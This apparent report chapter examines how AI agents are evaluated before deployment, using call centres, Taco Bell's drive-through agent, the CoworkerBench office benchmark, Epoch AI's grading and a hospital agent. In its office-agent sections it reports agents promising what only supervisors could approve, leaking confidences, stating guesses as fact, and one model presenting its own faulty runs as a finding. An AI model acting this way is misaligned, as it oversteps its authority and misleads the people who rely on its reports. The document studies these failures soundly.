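The bank also needed to know when the calls came, because a call centre has to have enough people for its busiest hours and a weekly figure doesn't show them. Spread evenly over seven 12-hour days, 2,000 calls is about 24 an hour across the whole bank. If the bot mostly took balance enquiries on quiet evenings, the saving on a busy Monday morning would have been even smaller.

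Service levels have the same weakness. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a week and answers 95 percent of them within a minute. If the 500 slow answers all fall in the five busiest hours, when 1,000 people ring, half of those callers wait more than a minute, and the weekly report still shows 95 percent. An earlier claim by Commonwealth Bank (2024) covered a whole financial year, in which the bank said AI-powered messaging in its app had helped cut call-centre waiting times by 40 percent.

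The overtime and the team leaders answering phones are examples of what David Woods calls extending capacity at the limits. They kept the service going, but they didn't appear in the count of calls saved. If the bank had gone ahead with the cuts, it would have had fewer people to ask for overtime the next time calls rose.

### What the containment rate counts

Customer-service teams often judge an AI agent by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human employee taking part. The measure is popular because companies can calculate it directly from call logs and it is closely related to cost.

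The containment rate counts every contact that ends with the agent as a success. Suppose 1,000 people ring a bank and the bot ends 500 of the calls without involving staff, a containment rate of 50 percent. Of those 500 callers, 350 got what they wanted, 50 gave up, and 100 rang again later in the week, so the bot solved the problem for 35 percent of all callers. Those who gave up look like the best outcomes in the figures, because they took no staff time and never came back. Any repeat call that the bot also ends counts as another success.

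The rate can even rise when the service gets worse. If a recording warns of a 40-minute wait for a person, more callers will hang up while still talking to the bot. The log counts those calls as handled by the bot, so the bot's recorded share of calls will be higher that morning.

To find the difference, the company can link calls from the same customer and count how many customers call again within a week. This identifies repeat callers but not customers who gave up or went to a branch instead. To find those, the company has to contact a sample of the customers who didn't call again and ask them.

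Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. In May 2025, its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began testing a group of remote human agents, and Siemiatkowski said that customers should always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

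This was only a partial return to human agents. Klarna told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two thirds of enquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent since launch. The second figure is more informative, because a bot that ended chats without solving customers' problems would probably have produced more repeat issues. Klarna didn't link its quality problem to busy periods.

### The calls left for staff

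An agent usually handles the easy contacts. This is sensible, and Commonwealth Bank stated it as an aim, but it changes the work that remains. The following example uses invented numbers.

A call centre receives 1,000 calls a day. Of these, 600 are simple and take three minutes each, and 400 are difficult and take nine. Staff therefore spend 600 × 3 + 400 × 9 = 5,400 minutes on the phone. Then a bot takes over 500 of the simple calls. As before, 100 of those callers ring back, and each now needs six minutes with a staff member, who has to find out what the bot told the caller.

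| Situation | Calls answered by staff | Average length | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 1,000 | 5.4 minutes | 5,400 |
| Bot takes 500 simple calls, nobody rings back | 500 | 7.8 minutes | 3,900 |
| Bot takes 500 simple calls, 100 callers ring back | 600 | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 |
| The same, on a day with 300 extra difficult calls | 900 | 8.0 minutes | 7,200 |

The bot has a containment rate of about 50 percent, but it reduces the staff's work by only a sixth, from 5,400 minutes to 4,500. A manager who halved the staff would have 2,700 minutes available for 4,500 minutes of work. Even if nobody rang back, the work would fall by only 28 percent.

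The last row could represent a day when a payment system fails. The bot can't help with any of the extra calls, because each customer wants to know about a particular missing payment. Without the bot, staff would have faced 8,100 minutes of work that day. The bot still saves 900 minutes, but this is only a ninth of the work, so it saves the smallest share when the call centre is under the most pressure.

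A bot that could trace the missing payments itself might take most of the extra calls. It might then be more useful in the surge than on an ordinary day, since software can answer many callers at once. How much an agent helps at the peak therefore depends on whether it can handle the calls that arrive in a surge, and the trial has to measure that directly.

The example also assumes that difficult calls take as long as they did before. They may take longer because staff no longer get the respite of simple calls, or less time if the bot has already collected the customer's details. A pilot can settle this if the team records how long staff spend on each call as well as how many calls they take.

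### The bank in 2026

Commonwealth Bank has since greatly expanded its use of AI. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a platform that handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. A central agent works out what the customer wants. It sends simple questions to a chatbot, takes regulated matters such as fraud disputes through a fixed sequence of steps, and passes seemingly vulnerable customers to a specialist, along with the context of the conversation.

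This design keeps the agent away from some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It sends those cases to the specialists, as in the example, which makes specialists the part of the system most likely to run short in a surge. The bank and Microsoft say they set criteria for operational readiness and built in safeguards and automatic escalation, but they have not published the criteria.

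The headline measure is the share of self-service messaging interactions that the bank resolved within the messaging channel, which was about 84.6 percent in May 2026. That is high for a system of this size, but it covers one month, and its published accounts don't explain how the bank counts a customer who stops replying and then phones.

It is unclear what became of the 2025 voice bot. Microsoft's account describes voice bots as a future extension of the new platform. The bank does use AI on its phone lines. Commonwealth Bank's *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation* says the bank tells callers when AI is involved and lets them choose another channel. The bank said in 2025 that it was reviewing its internal processes after the mistake, but it does not seem to have published the result.

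The bank has since announced that it is spending A$140 million to connect its digital, phone and branch services (Commonwealth Bank, *CommBank invests $140 million to unify customer experience*, 2026) and that it intends to use the central agent outside its retail bank (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that the bank was also cutting 43 more jobs at its subsidiary Bankwest, six of them as a direct result of automation.

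### Taco Bell's ordering agent

Speech recognition is harder at a drive-through than on a bank's phone line because engines are noisy, passengers shout from the back seat and customers change their minds. Taco Bell has used a voice agent to take drive-through orders since 2023. On 31 July 2024, its parent company, Yum Brands, announced that it was testing the agent at more than 100 drive-throughs in 13 states and planned to expand to hundreds, according to Popular Science's *AI is coming to a Taco Bell drive-thru near you*.

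With so many restaurants, the trial must have included thousands of rushes. But Taco Bell doesn't appear to have published how it chose the restaurants, what counted as success or whether it looked at the busiest hours separately. Restaurant Business reported that the company publicly justified the expansion by citing better order accuracy, shorter waits and easier work for staff. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, said the company was not seeing lower labour costs.

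The last point fits what staff do in a rush. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) calls the headset the hardest job in the restaurant at dinner time, because one worker takes orders from a line of cars and repeats them back over road noise. The agent takes over the talking, but somebody still has to listen for trouble and step in, usually while doing another job. A count of completed orders doesn't measure the attention this takes.

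By August 2025, the agent was in more than 500 restaurants, and videos of its failures had spread online. In one widely reported case, it accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025). Presumably nobody had written a rule for this exception, because no worker would need to be told a maximum number of waters. One such order among two million has no effect on average accuracy. Pranks also depend partly on scale, since people are more likely to try them once they have heard of the system and seen others do it.

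Mathews told the Wall Street Journal that month that the agent sometimes let him down and sometimes really surprised him. Very busy restaurants with long lines might do better with a person taking orders, according to Briefly's summary of the interview, *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*. Mathews said the company would coach each restaurant on when to use the agent and when to "really monitor voice AI and jump in as necessary".

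A busy restaurant might want this even if the agent makes no more mistakes at noon than at three. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to sort out a garbled order. That delays one customer at three o'clock, but at noon it also delays the eight cars behind. The two delays count equally in an average of order times.

Taco Bell responded sensibly by asking where and when the agent works instead of whether it works, and by drawing on existing data from millions of orders. But the timing was awkward, because the company was still working out when to use the agent after expanding it to five times as many restaurants as in the 2024 test.

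### Growth since the doubts

By July 2026, Taco Bell had its AI ordering agent in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. McDonald's, which withdrew an earlier system in 2024, plans to start introducing a new one in the United States in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). These developments weigh against the conclusion of McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) that, for the moment, only people seemed able to take drive-through orders.

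Taco Bell and its supplier, Omilia, now emphasise staff retention, which they say is higher in restaurants with the agent than in those without it. Omilia also says that orders take no longer than with a person. Both claims appear in Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. A Yum executive made the same claim about retention in October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*).

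Staff retention is a useful measure because it reflects the busy hours, whose effect is diluted in an average order time. If the agent made the dinner rush worse, workers would notice and some would leave. But the restaurants that adopted the agent may already have been better run, and employees could be content while customers wait longer. Neither company has said whether restaurants still switch the agent off at certain hours, which would be the most direct evidence of how well it works at peak demand.

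There is little independent evidence. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* describes a 2025 study by the research firm Intouch Insight, in which mystery shoppers made 120 visits to Taco Bell, Wendy's and Bojangles restaurants where a voice agent took the order. Employees stepped in on 22 percent of the visits. With so few visits, the true rate for the three chains could be from about 15 to 30 percent.

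Bojangles, a fried-chicken chain, has the best candidate for a deployment that has held up under load. Its agent takes more than a million orders a week at nearly 500 restaurants with a 98 percent success rate, according to a company statement in QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026), and the chain plans to add another 100 restaurants by mid-2027. At the sister burger chains Checkers and Rally's, an agent takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the share that needs a crew member has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

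These agents work at high volume, and they have an advantage over Waymo's cars in the blackout because each restaurant has its own staff within earshot. But the published figures are totals, which are consistent with a wide range of success rates during the rush. A million orders a week at 500 restaurants is 2,000 per restaurant, of which 2 percent, or 40, fail. Suppose a quarter of the orders, 500 a week, come during the rush. If all 40 failures happened then, the success rate in the rush would be 92 percent, and an employee already short of time would have to deal with one order in 12 or 13. If the failures were spread evenly, it would be one in 50.

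## Office agents and the rules nobody wrote down

Call centres and restaurants can roughly predict their busy hours. Offices have busy periods too, but many irregular situations there arise from dealing with other people. Someone has to approve an offer, someone else needs to hear about a delay, and a customer may not be entitled to know what the staff know. Manuals cover only some of these situations. Evidence on how agents handle the others was mostly anecdotal until 2026, when researchers built simulated offices and counted the agents' mistakes.

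### Four gaps in a written rule

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations often give an AI system only the rule for the normal case. Experienced staff also know where the rule breaks down and what to find out before applying it. Li and Zhao divide the missing knowledge into four gaps:

- The boundary gap: the manual prescribes an action but leaves out the cases in which that action went badly.
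- The runtime-value gap: staff know which fact decides the matter, such as who owns a file, but nobody has established it for the case at hand.
- The responsibility gap: the manual sends "complex cases" to a human without specifying what the human has to decide.
- The learning gap: after a failure, the organisation adds another prohibition and doesn't ask whether its rule overlooked something that mattered.

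Li and Zhao give the example of a policy of showing an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution. One customer wanted to know the exact refund, and repeated sympathy made the customer angrier. Li and Zhao think the better lesson is that the agent misjudged what the customer needed, though a manager might conclude that the empathy was wrong. They would have the agent hand over any case where it can't tell whether the customer wants acknowledgement or a concrete remedy.

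The example is not a very convincing description of current agents. If the customer writes "just tell me how much I'm getting back", the message makes clear what they need, and a current language model would probably answer the question regardless of what the manual recommends.

The case is harder if the agent understands the request but doesn't know which figure it may give. Suppose the written rule allows €30, but staff usually add €6 for postage when a customer has complained twice, provided the supervisor agrees. An agent that offers €30 follows the manual but annoys the customer, while one that offers €36 has learned the custom but made a promise that only the supervisor can make. Making the agent more tactful would not close this responsibility gap.

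A shadow deployment would probably miss the original failure. The agent's first sympathetic reply would look reasonable next to the clerk's, and the customer would never receive the later replies that cause the trouble.

The paper is mainly an argument, and its authors leave their method for writing down the missing conditions for others to test. The diagnosis also draws on older fieldwork, including Suchman's work and Orr's study of copier technicians, so it adds little independent evidence that the gaps cause failures in today's agents.

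### A working day among simulated colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the problem. An agent takes one employee's place for a day in a small simulated organisation. It starts with a job title, an email address and a folder of the material a new employee would get, such as the firm's handbook, but no assigned task. Work is already in the inbox or arrives during the day from colleagues, who are played by another language model and have their own goals and authority. Each step takes 30 simulated seconds, so the agent can miss deadlines.

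The benchmark has 100 such days in 60 occupations, with 482 colleagues in all. Researchers wrote or approved 566 checks, each on one thing the agent must or must not do, and an agent passes a day only if it passes every check for that day.

On one of these days, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent must rearrange the schedule and tell everyone affected, including an advertiser. It may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent can find this rule in the advertiser's contract, which is in its files. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, passed every check on one of its three attempts. On the other two, it offered the slot before the sales manager had agreed, and on one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer.

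Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each day three times. The table gives results for some of the models at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
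| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 35.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% |

The gap between the last two columns is a problem for pilots because each case happens only once. If GPT-6.2 Astra handles the advertiser correctly one time in three, as its attempts suggest, a pilot that includes one such case has a one-in-three chance of recording no error on it. Repetition solves this for common types of case but not for rare ones.

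On average, the agents passed 92.8 percent of the technical checks, which an agent can pass alone with what it was given. Among the organisational checks, which depended on other people, they passed 61.3 percent of those on discretion and fairness and 76.3 percent of the rest. The three strongest configurations failed 305 attempts on days that had both kinds of check, and they passed every technical check in 79 percent of those failed attempts. A pilot team that inspected only the finished schedules, figures and records would have counted that 79 percent as successes.

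At the higher reasoning effort, agents failed 30 percent fewer of the checks that required them to act, but only 10 percent fewer of those that required them to hold back.

These scores don't translate directly into failure rates for a real office. The researchers kept only days that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so an ordinary office day is probably easier. The simulated colleagues may also be more patient than real people. But the benchmark may be too easy in another respect, because the researchers, to be fair to the agent, based every check on something it could have learned somewhere in the simulated world. That rules out customs that have left no trace, so CoworkerBench mostly tests whether agents notice and respect limits that the manual doesn't put in front of them. It also classifies days by the kind of difficulty, not by how busy they are, so it can't show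 whether agents do worse on busier days.

### Failures that a silent log would show

Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify what the agent did wrong in the failed attempts. Across all models and settings, it attributed 6,228 failed checks to the agents. The most common kinds of error were missing a better option, waiting past a deadline and not telling someone who needed to know. Failing to ask the person who had the answer was less than half as common. Changing someone else's work without consent was the rarest of the 25 kinds.

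The benchmark did not include a silent run. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on how shadow deployment works.

| What the agent did | Failed checks | Visible in a shadow log? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a better option that was available | 594 | Only if the employee took that option and recorded it |
| Waited past a known deadline | 573 | Yes, if the log includes the deadline |
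| Didn't tell someone who needed to know | 532 | Only if the employee told them in writing |
| Left for the day with work still coming in | 450 | Yes |
| Stated a guess as fact | 368 | Yes, to a reviewer who knows the facts |
| Hinted at a secret while declining to share it | 333 | Only to a reviewer who knows the secret |
| Didn't ask the person who knew | 274 | Rarely, because the employee may have asked in person |
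| Gave in to pressure from someone without authority | 271 | Rarely, because nobody puts pressure on a silent agent |
| Promised what someone else had to approve | 243 | Only to a reviewer who knows who must approve it |
| Changed someone else's work without consent | 65 | The change, yes; the missing consent, perhaps not |

Software could find most timing failures by comparing the log with a calendar. Timing failures account for 1,131 failed checks, or 18 percent, including 108 cases in which the agent prepared something but never sent it. The log can still be misleading, because the employee will normally have met the deadline, leaving the agent no chance to miss it.

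Only a reviewer who knows the office can spot most of the other failures. For example, a draft email offering the advertiser a slot at 9:30 looks like good service to anybody who hasn't read the contract.

In an experiment in the same study, five of the models each read 446 attempts three times, without the list of checks, and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the attempts that had failed. In 39 percent of the cases where they overlooked a failed check that human reviewers considered fair, they had described the act in question and called it right. On the two days with the unapproved offer, all 30 readings were favourable, and 19 of them mentioned the offer with approval.

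A cheaper model did much better with the list of checks. Its judgments on individual checks matched what two human reviewers had agreed 97.8 percent of the time. An organisation can therefore get a reliable review of its shadow log from a language model if it first writes down the rules that matter. But it can't write down rules it doesn't know its staff follow, and without those rules the review is likely to pass work that it should fail.

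### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had its staff grade agents on tasks like their own. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general capability.

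In the previous round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models' work met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

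Two of the mistakes show how a trial could miss such failures. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A log of completed steps would record that the agent had run the experiment and written it up, and only a reader who knew what such results normally look like would suspect a problem with the set-up.

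The other mistake concerned house style. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model made a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The designer presumably knew what to leave out, which is hard to learn from finished charts because they don't show what was omitted.

A small organisation made these judgements about its own work, and its staff may be strict when grading a system that could replace them. But they know the standard from daily use, so this kind of offline test is more informative than a comparison with old files. The test is slow, because people have to read and mark everything. Having the agents do the marking would be risky, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

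Performance is also improving quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable, but its style and accuracy were so poor that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Staff now partly automate that step.

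### A clinical agent in live use

Published accounts of office agents in live use rarely describe what happened between the trial and full operation. One of the more detailed accounts comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. These can affect many organs, often weeks or months after treatment, and doctors usually record the signs in free text. Every morning, the agent reads new notes, proposes a severity grade with supporting passages, and sends the result to the research team to check. Research coordinators would otherwise do this work by reading charts.

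The team put less than 20 percent of its effort into the model and its instructions, and more than 80 percent into connecting the data, validating the output, showing that the system was worth its cost, watching for changes in its behaviour, and settling who was responsible for what. In *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, a summary for MIT Sloan, Walsh writes that an organisation should therefore expect about four hours of implementation for every hour spent on the model. The split is the team's own figure for a single project. Kate Kellogg, one of the lead authors, told Walsh that other areas, such as retail, might need a lighter touch.

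Part of this effort went into recording unwritten judgement. The team first spent about six months preparing an answer key to score the agent against. Two people labelled each note, and an oncologist settled their disagreements. The labellers needed strict guidelines, cheat sheets and a collection of ambiguous cases. They had to agree, for example, how to label something a patient had reported but no clinician had confirmed. Gallifant and colleagues say that without this work they could not have told the model's errors from errors in the labels.

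On this answer key, the agent had a sensitivity of 84 percent, and 95 percent of its detections were correct. Research coordinators then used it on past records. After that, it ran silently for three months, while the team checked its alerts but did not share them with other clinicians. The hospital group is now introducing the agent to help register patients for a biobank, a collection of samples for research.

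Real data exposed several problems:

- The hospital's central system cut notes into two-line pieces and removed their formatting to save storage. This affected how the notes looked to the people who had to check the agent's work.
- The agent sometimes blamed a symptom on immunotherapy when the note did not mention the treatment. The team had to review notes by hand to understand such errors, because overall accuracy did not explain them.
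- Suppliers updated their models about monthly, and the team had to rebuild parts of the system every few months. Evidence from one stage could therefore concern a different version from the one that entered the next.
- The team had planned to analyse notes immediately, but registration only had to happen within 96 hours. A daily run was enough and saved a great deal of engineering.

Gallifant and colleagues also credit the gradual rollout with revealing usability and safety problems long before full release. This is good evidence that staged deployment finds faults in data, software and planning. It is weaker evidence about departures from procedure, because the field guide is mainly about building and running the system, and a separate paper covers the agent's performance in detail. The guide doesn't report whether the agent did worse when clinics were busy and doctors wrote shorter notes.

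### The people who make a pilot work

The field guide gives an unusually open account of how many people supported the agent. "Bridge engineers" turned prototypes into dependable software. A "data concierge" team helped projects find the right records, and coordinators checked the results. When a pilot is less carefully documented, this labour can go unrecorded, and the agent then gets the credit for it.

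*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-person account of this. The narrator, a university employee, wanted colleagues without technical skills to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot about a staff development fund. The transaction log for one faculty was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year, too many for Copilot to read at once. The narrator wrote a script that combined and summarised the data into short reports, then gave those to Copilot. This worked, and to a colleague typing a question, Copilot would have seemed to understand the fund.

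The script ran outside the university's official systems. It left the non-technical staff dependent on its maintainer, although the project was meant to make them more independent. The narrator found the political work harder than the programming. Colleagues worried about their jobs, one manager publicly questioned the narrator's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing. Institutional obstacles once held up progress for months, until a senior academic stepped in.

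This is one person's account of a dispute they took part in, and Lee and colleagues did not evaluate a pilot. The technical obstacle may also be out of date, since a current agent could probably write the script itself. But this kind of hidden help could easily distort a pilot's results. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 requests, but a project member repaired the data for 25 of those 90 beforehand without recording it. If all 25 would otherwise have failed, the agent's own success rate is 65 percent. The next department to adopt it will get close to 65 percent unless someone there does the same repairs.

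The repairs are unrecorded departures from procedure, made by the project team instead of ordinary staff. Committed team members are most likely to step in when the input is irregular. Their help is sensible and often necessary, but leaving it out of the results hides both the agent's weaknesses and the cost of running it. A team could record who helped, with what and for how long, although people who want a project to succeed may be reluctant to show how much it depends on them.

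### What agents can learn from tickets and chats

Unwritten practice is arguably becoming less of an obstacle, because an agent can learn from more than the manual. With access to old tickets, chat threads and closed cases, it can read more of an office's history in an hour than a new employee would in months, and it may work out what people actually do. Orr's copier technicians told one another their war stories aloud, but in an office that works by chat, many such stories are in writing.

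CoworkerBench offers some support for this. Professionals took the agent's place on 27 of the days, and the researchers graded them on the same checks.

| Kind of check | Professionals | Average of eleven models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Dependent on other people, apart from discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The best agent led in all three groups, so it was evidently good at picking up a firm's limits from files and messages. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock eight times as fast as normal. They had an AI assistant on about two thirds of the workdays. In 204 of the 286 cases where they explained a missed check, they said they would, or probably would, have met it in their own job. The results suggest that a leading agent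 can outdo a hurried newcomer, but they don't show how it would compare with someone who has worked in the office for five years.

Better models make fewer mistakes of every kind, but leaks fall the least. Between the three weakest and the three strongest configurations, work left undone fell by a factor of 5.4, overstepping by 2.4 and leaks by 1.7. The three strongest still failed 31.4 percent of the checks on keeping a confidence, compared with 8.3 percent of all other checks. Across 15 models, general capability was only weakly related to how well a model kept confidences, although that result rests on 36 checks. Giving an office agent access to every chat in the company may therefore help it learn unwritten rules but also give it more to leak.

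What an agent can learn depends on what people wrote down. Suppose the refund agent reads 200 closed cases from days when the warehouse system was down. All of them are marked "return confirmed", so it learns nothing about paying refunds based on a photo. If it also reads the chat in which clerks ask the supervisor whether a photo will do, it could learn the workaround and its limits. If the clerks asked in person, the agent can find out only by asking them.

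Asking staff might work well, and an agent that regularly asked would be safer than one that guessed. But staff have to be willing to answer. Li and Zhao warn that a lasting record of failures, with names attached, can discourage the frankness that makes the record useful. The Australian nurses lowered their voices when they described their workarounds, even to a researcher. Office workers who know that an agent reads their chats may stop mentioning workarounds there, and the written record would then match the manual more closely than it did before the agent arrived.

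## What published exit criteria measure

Commonwealth Bank, Taco Bell and Waymo have published little about how they decided that their agents were ready for wider use. But researchers, consultants and governments published many general schemes in 2026 for moving an agent from shadow deployment to a pilot and then to full release. Most are proposals that their authors have tried only on simulated or artificial data, if at all, but they show what a careful organisation might currently require.

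Published exit criteria do not follow a common standard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that the field has no widely accepted measure of how much testing an agent needs. It also cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of the tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar qualities. Most of those covered security, so few developers seem to test what an agent does when a tool stops responding or too many requests arrive.

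### Days, outputs and approval rates

The simplest schemes fix the length of a trial. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a 90-day plan for small and medium-sized companies. The company uses the first 45 days to choose a process and prepare the pilot. The agent then runs in shadow mode for 25 days. For the next 15 days it handles real cases, with employees approving the standard ones while the team tests escalations and the off switch. In the last five days, managers decide whether quality, governance and the effect on employees are acceptable. The agent is therefore exposed to live work on at most 40 of the 90 days.

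Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, count outputs instead of days. They divide an agent's work on each skill into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and calculate a correction rate for each window:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ *N*

The agent gains authority over a skill if its latest rate is below a set limit, that rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, and a human authorises the change. If the company has an automatic quality score it trusts, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. The company chooses *N* and the limits.

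The rule is precise enough that we can identify cases it would misjudge. Suppose the warehouse system in the refund example fails, and clerks have to correct 8 percent of the agent's outputs instead of the usual 2. Three windows later, the system is working again and the rate is back at 2 percent. The rule counts this as an improvement, although the agent has not changed. An agent that needed no corrections from the start would also be misjudged, because its correction rate could never fall and so, strictly speaking, it would never qualify.

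The length of the trial also depends on how many refunds the agent handles a day. If *N* is 500 and the agent handles 1,000 a day, the four required windows take two days. A higher volume shortens the trial and makes it less likely to include an outage or the end of a month.

tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot*, a guide on an engineering blog, gives the most concrete figures. Users should accept a set share of the agent's suggestions, commonly 70 percent for internal tools, before it starts preparing actions for approval. If people then approve about 95 percent of its actions in a narrowly defined type of case, the team can consider letting it act alone there. The blog gives no source for either figure.

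Correction and approval rates depend on the reviewer as well as the agent, as all three works acknowledge. Koch and Wellbrock warn that a very low override rate may mean either excellent performance or dangerous over-trust. tianpan.co suggests timing approvals, because a person who approves an action in 0.3 seconds hasn't read it. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting checks among the outputs to see whether reviewers are still paying attention.

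The problem is probably worst when the workload is heavy. Suppose that on a quiet day the agent gets 6 percent of its outputs wrong and reviewers correct five in six of these, which gives a correction rate of 5 percent. On a busy day it gets 10 percent wrong, but hurried reviewers correct only three in ten of these. The correction rate falls to 3 percent, which would count as an improvement even though the agent's error rate rose.

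### Results by segment, shift and season

The better schemes don't rely on a single average, because a 20-point drop in accuracy in a segment with a tenth of the traffic lowers the overall figure by only two points. Under tianpan.co's criteria, the shadow period ends only when the team has seen enough of every important kind of input, however many days that takes. Every segment must also do at least as well as the existing process, and error rates and delays must stay within limits under realistic load.

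This rule is too strict if read literally. An agent exactly as good as the clerks has a roughly even chance of looking slightly worse in each segment. With ten segments, the chance that it looks worse in none of them is about 1 in 1,000. A team therefore has to decide beforehand how much worse than the clerks the agent may do in a segment.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a careful test for updates that agents make to themselves. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable loss for each protected ability before seeing any results. An update passes only if the data make a larger loss unlikely. The test requires a lot of data. In Lonkar's simulations, with 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 to check the scoring for each measure, it accepted only 53 to 76 percent of the updates that were real improvements. With 20,000 of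 each, it accepted all of them.

*MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) recommends that teams set their criteria before testing, such as a minimum success rate and a maximum delay, and then report results by workload, difficulty and data sensitivity. "Workload" here means the kind of task, so a team could follow this advice without separating results from quiet and busy hours. In the paper's simulation, the best method for choosing an agent's next steps succeeded in 79.4 percent of tasks overall, but in 83.5 percent of research tasks and 74.6 percent of document tasks.

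*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording how people and agents share work, comes closer to covering the conditions that mattered on the Dutch wards. The evidence it recommends for promoting an agent includes stable performance across shifts, teams and data conditions. A hospital that checked this would have noticed the evening rounds. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that interpret satellite images during disasters, allows an agent to leave shadow mode only after its agreement with human analysts has held up across several types of event, so an agent tested only on floods would not qualify. Both documents leave the thresholds to each field.

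Seasons receive less attention. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) recommend evaluating a system that forecasts medicine sales over several seasonal cycles "where feasible". This applies to a replay of old sales records, which is sensible because the records already exist, and the live pilot can be shorter. For an agent, however, a replay is only an offline test. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also propose reporting results by stock availability and demand level, and testing the system with missing data, stockouts and failed exports.

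*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives abnormal operation the most weight. An agent first has to handle every known past failure correctly. It then faces unusual inputs, attacks and very long tasks in a simulation, where the rate of catastrophic events must stay below a limit such as 0.1 percent. After passing both stages, it runs in shadow mode or on limited live traffic, with automatic rollback. A team could follow these steps and still not test for a shortage of people to answer the agent's questions, which is what overwhelmed Waymo's remote desk.

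### Official rules in Singapore and the EU

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with new practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework recommends that organisations test an agent's entire workflow, including how several agents behave together, and then release the agent gradually, starting with certain users or features, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

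Testing agents together is good advice, because some failures arise only when agents interact. But the framework is general guidance, and Weber and Taneja count it among the frameworks that are too high-level to determine when an agent should gain autonomy. More detail may follow, because IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents when the framework launched, according to the announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

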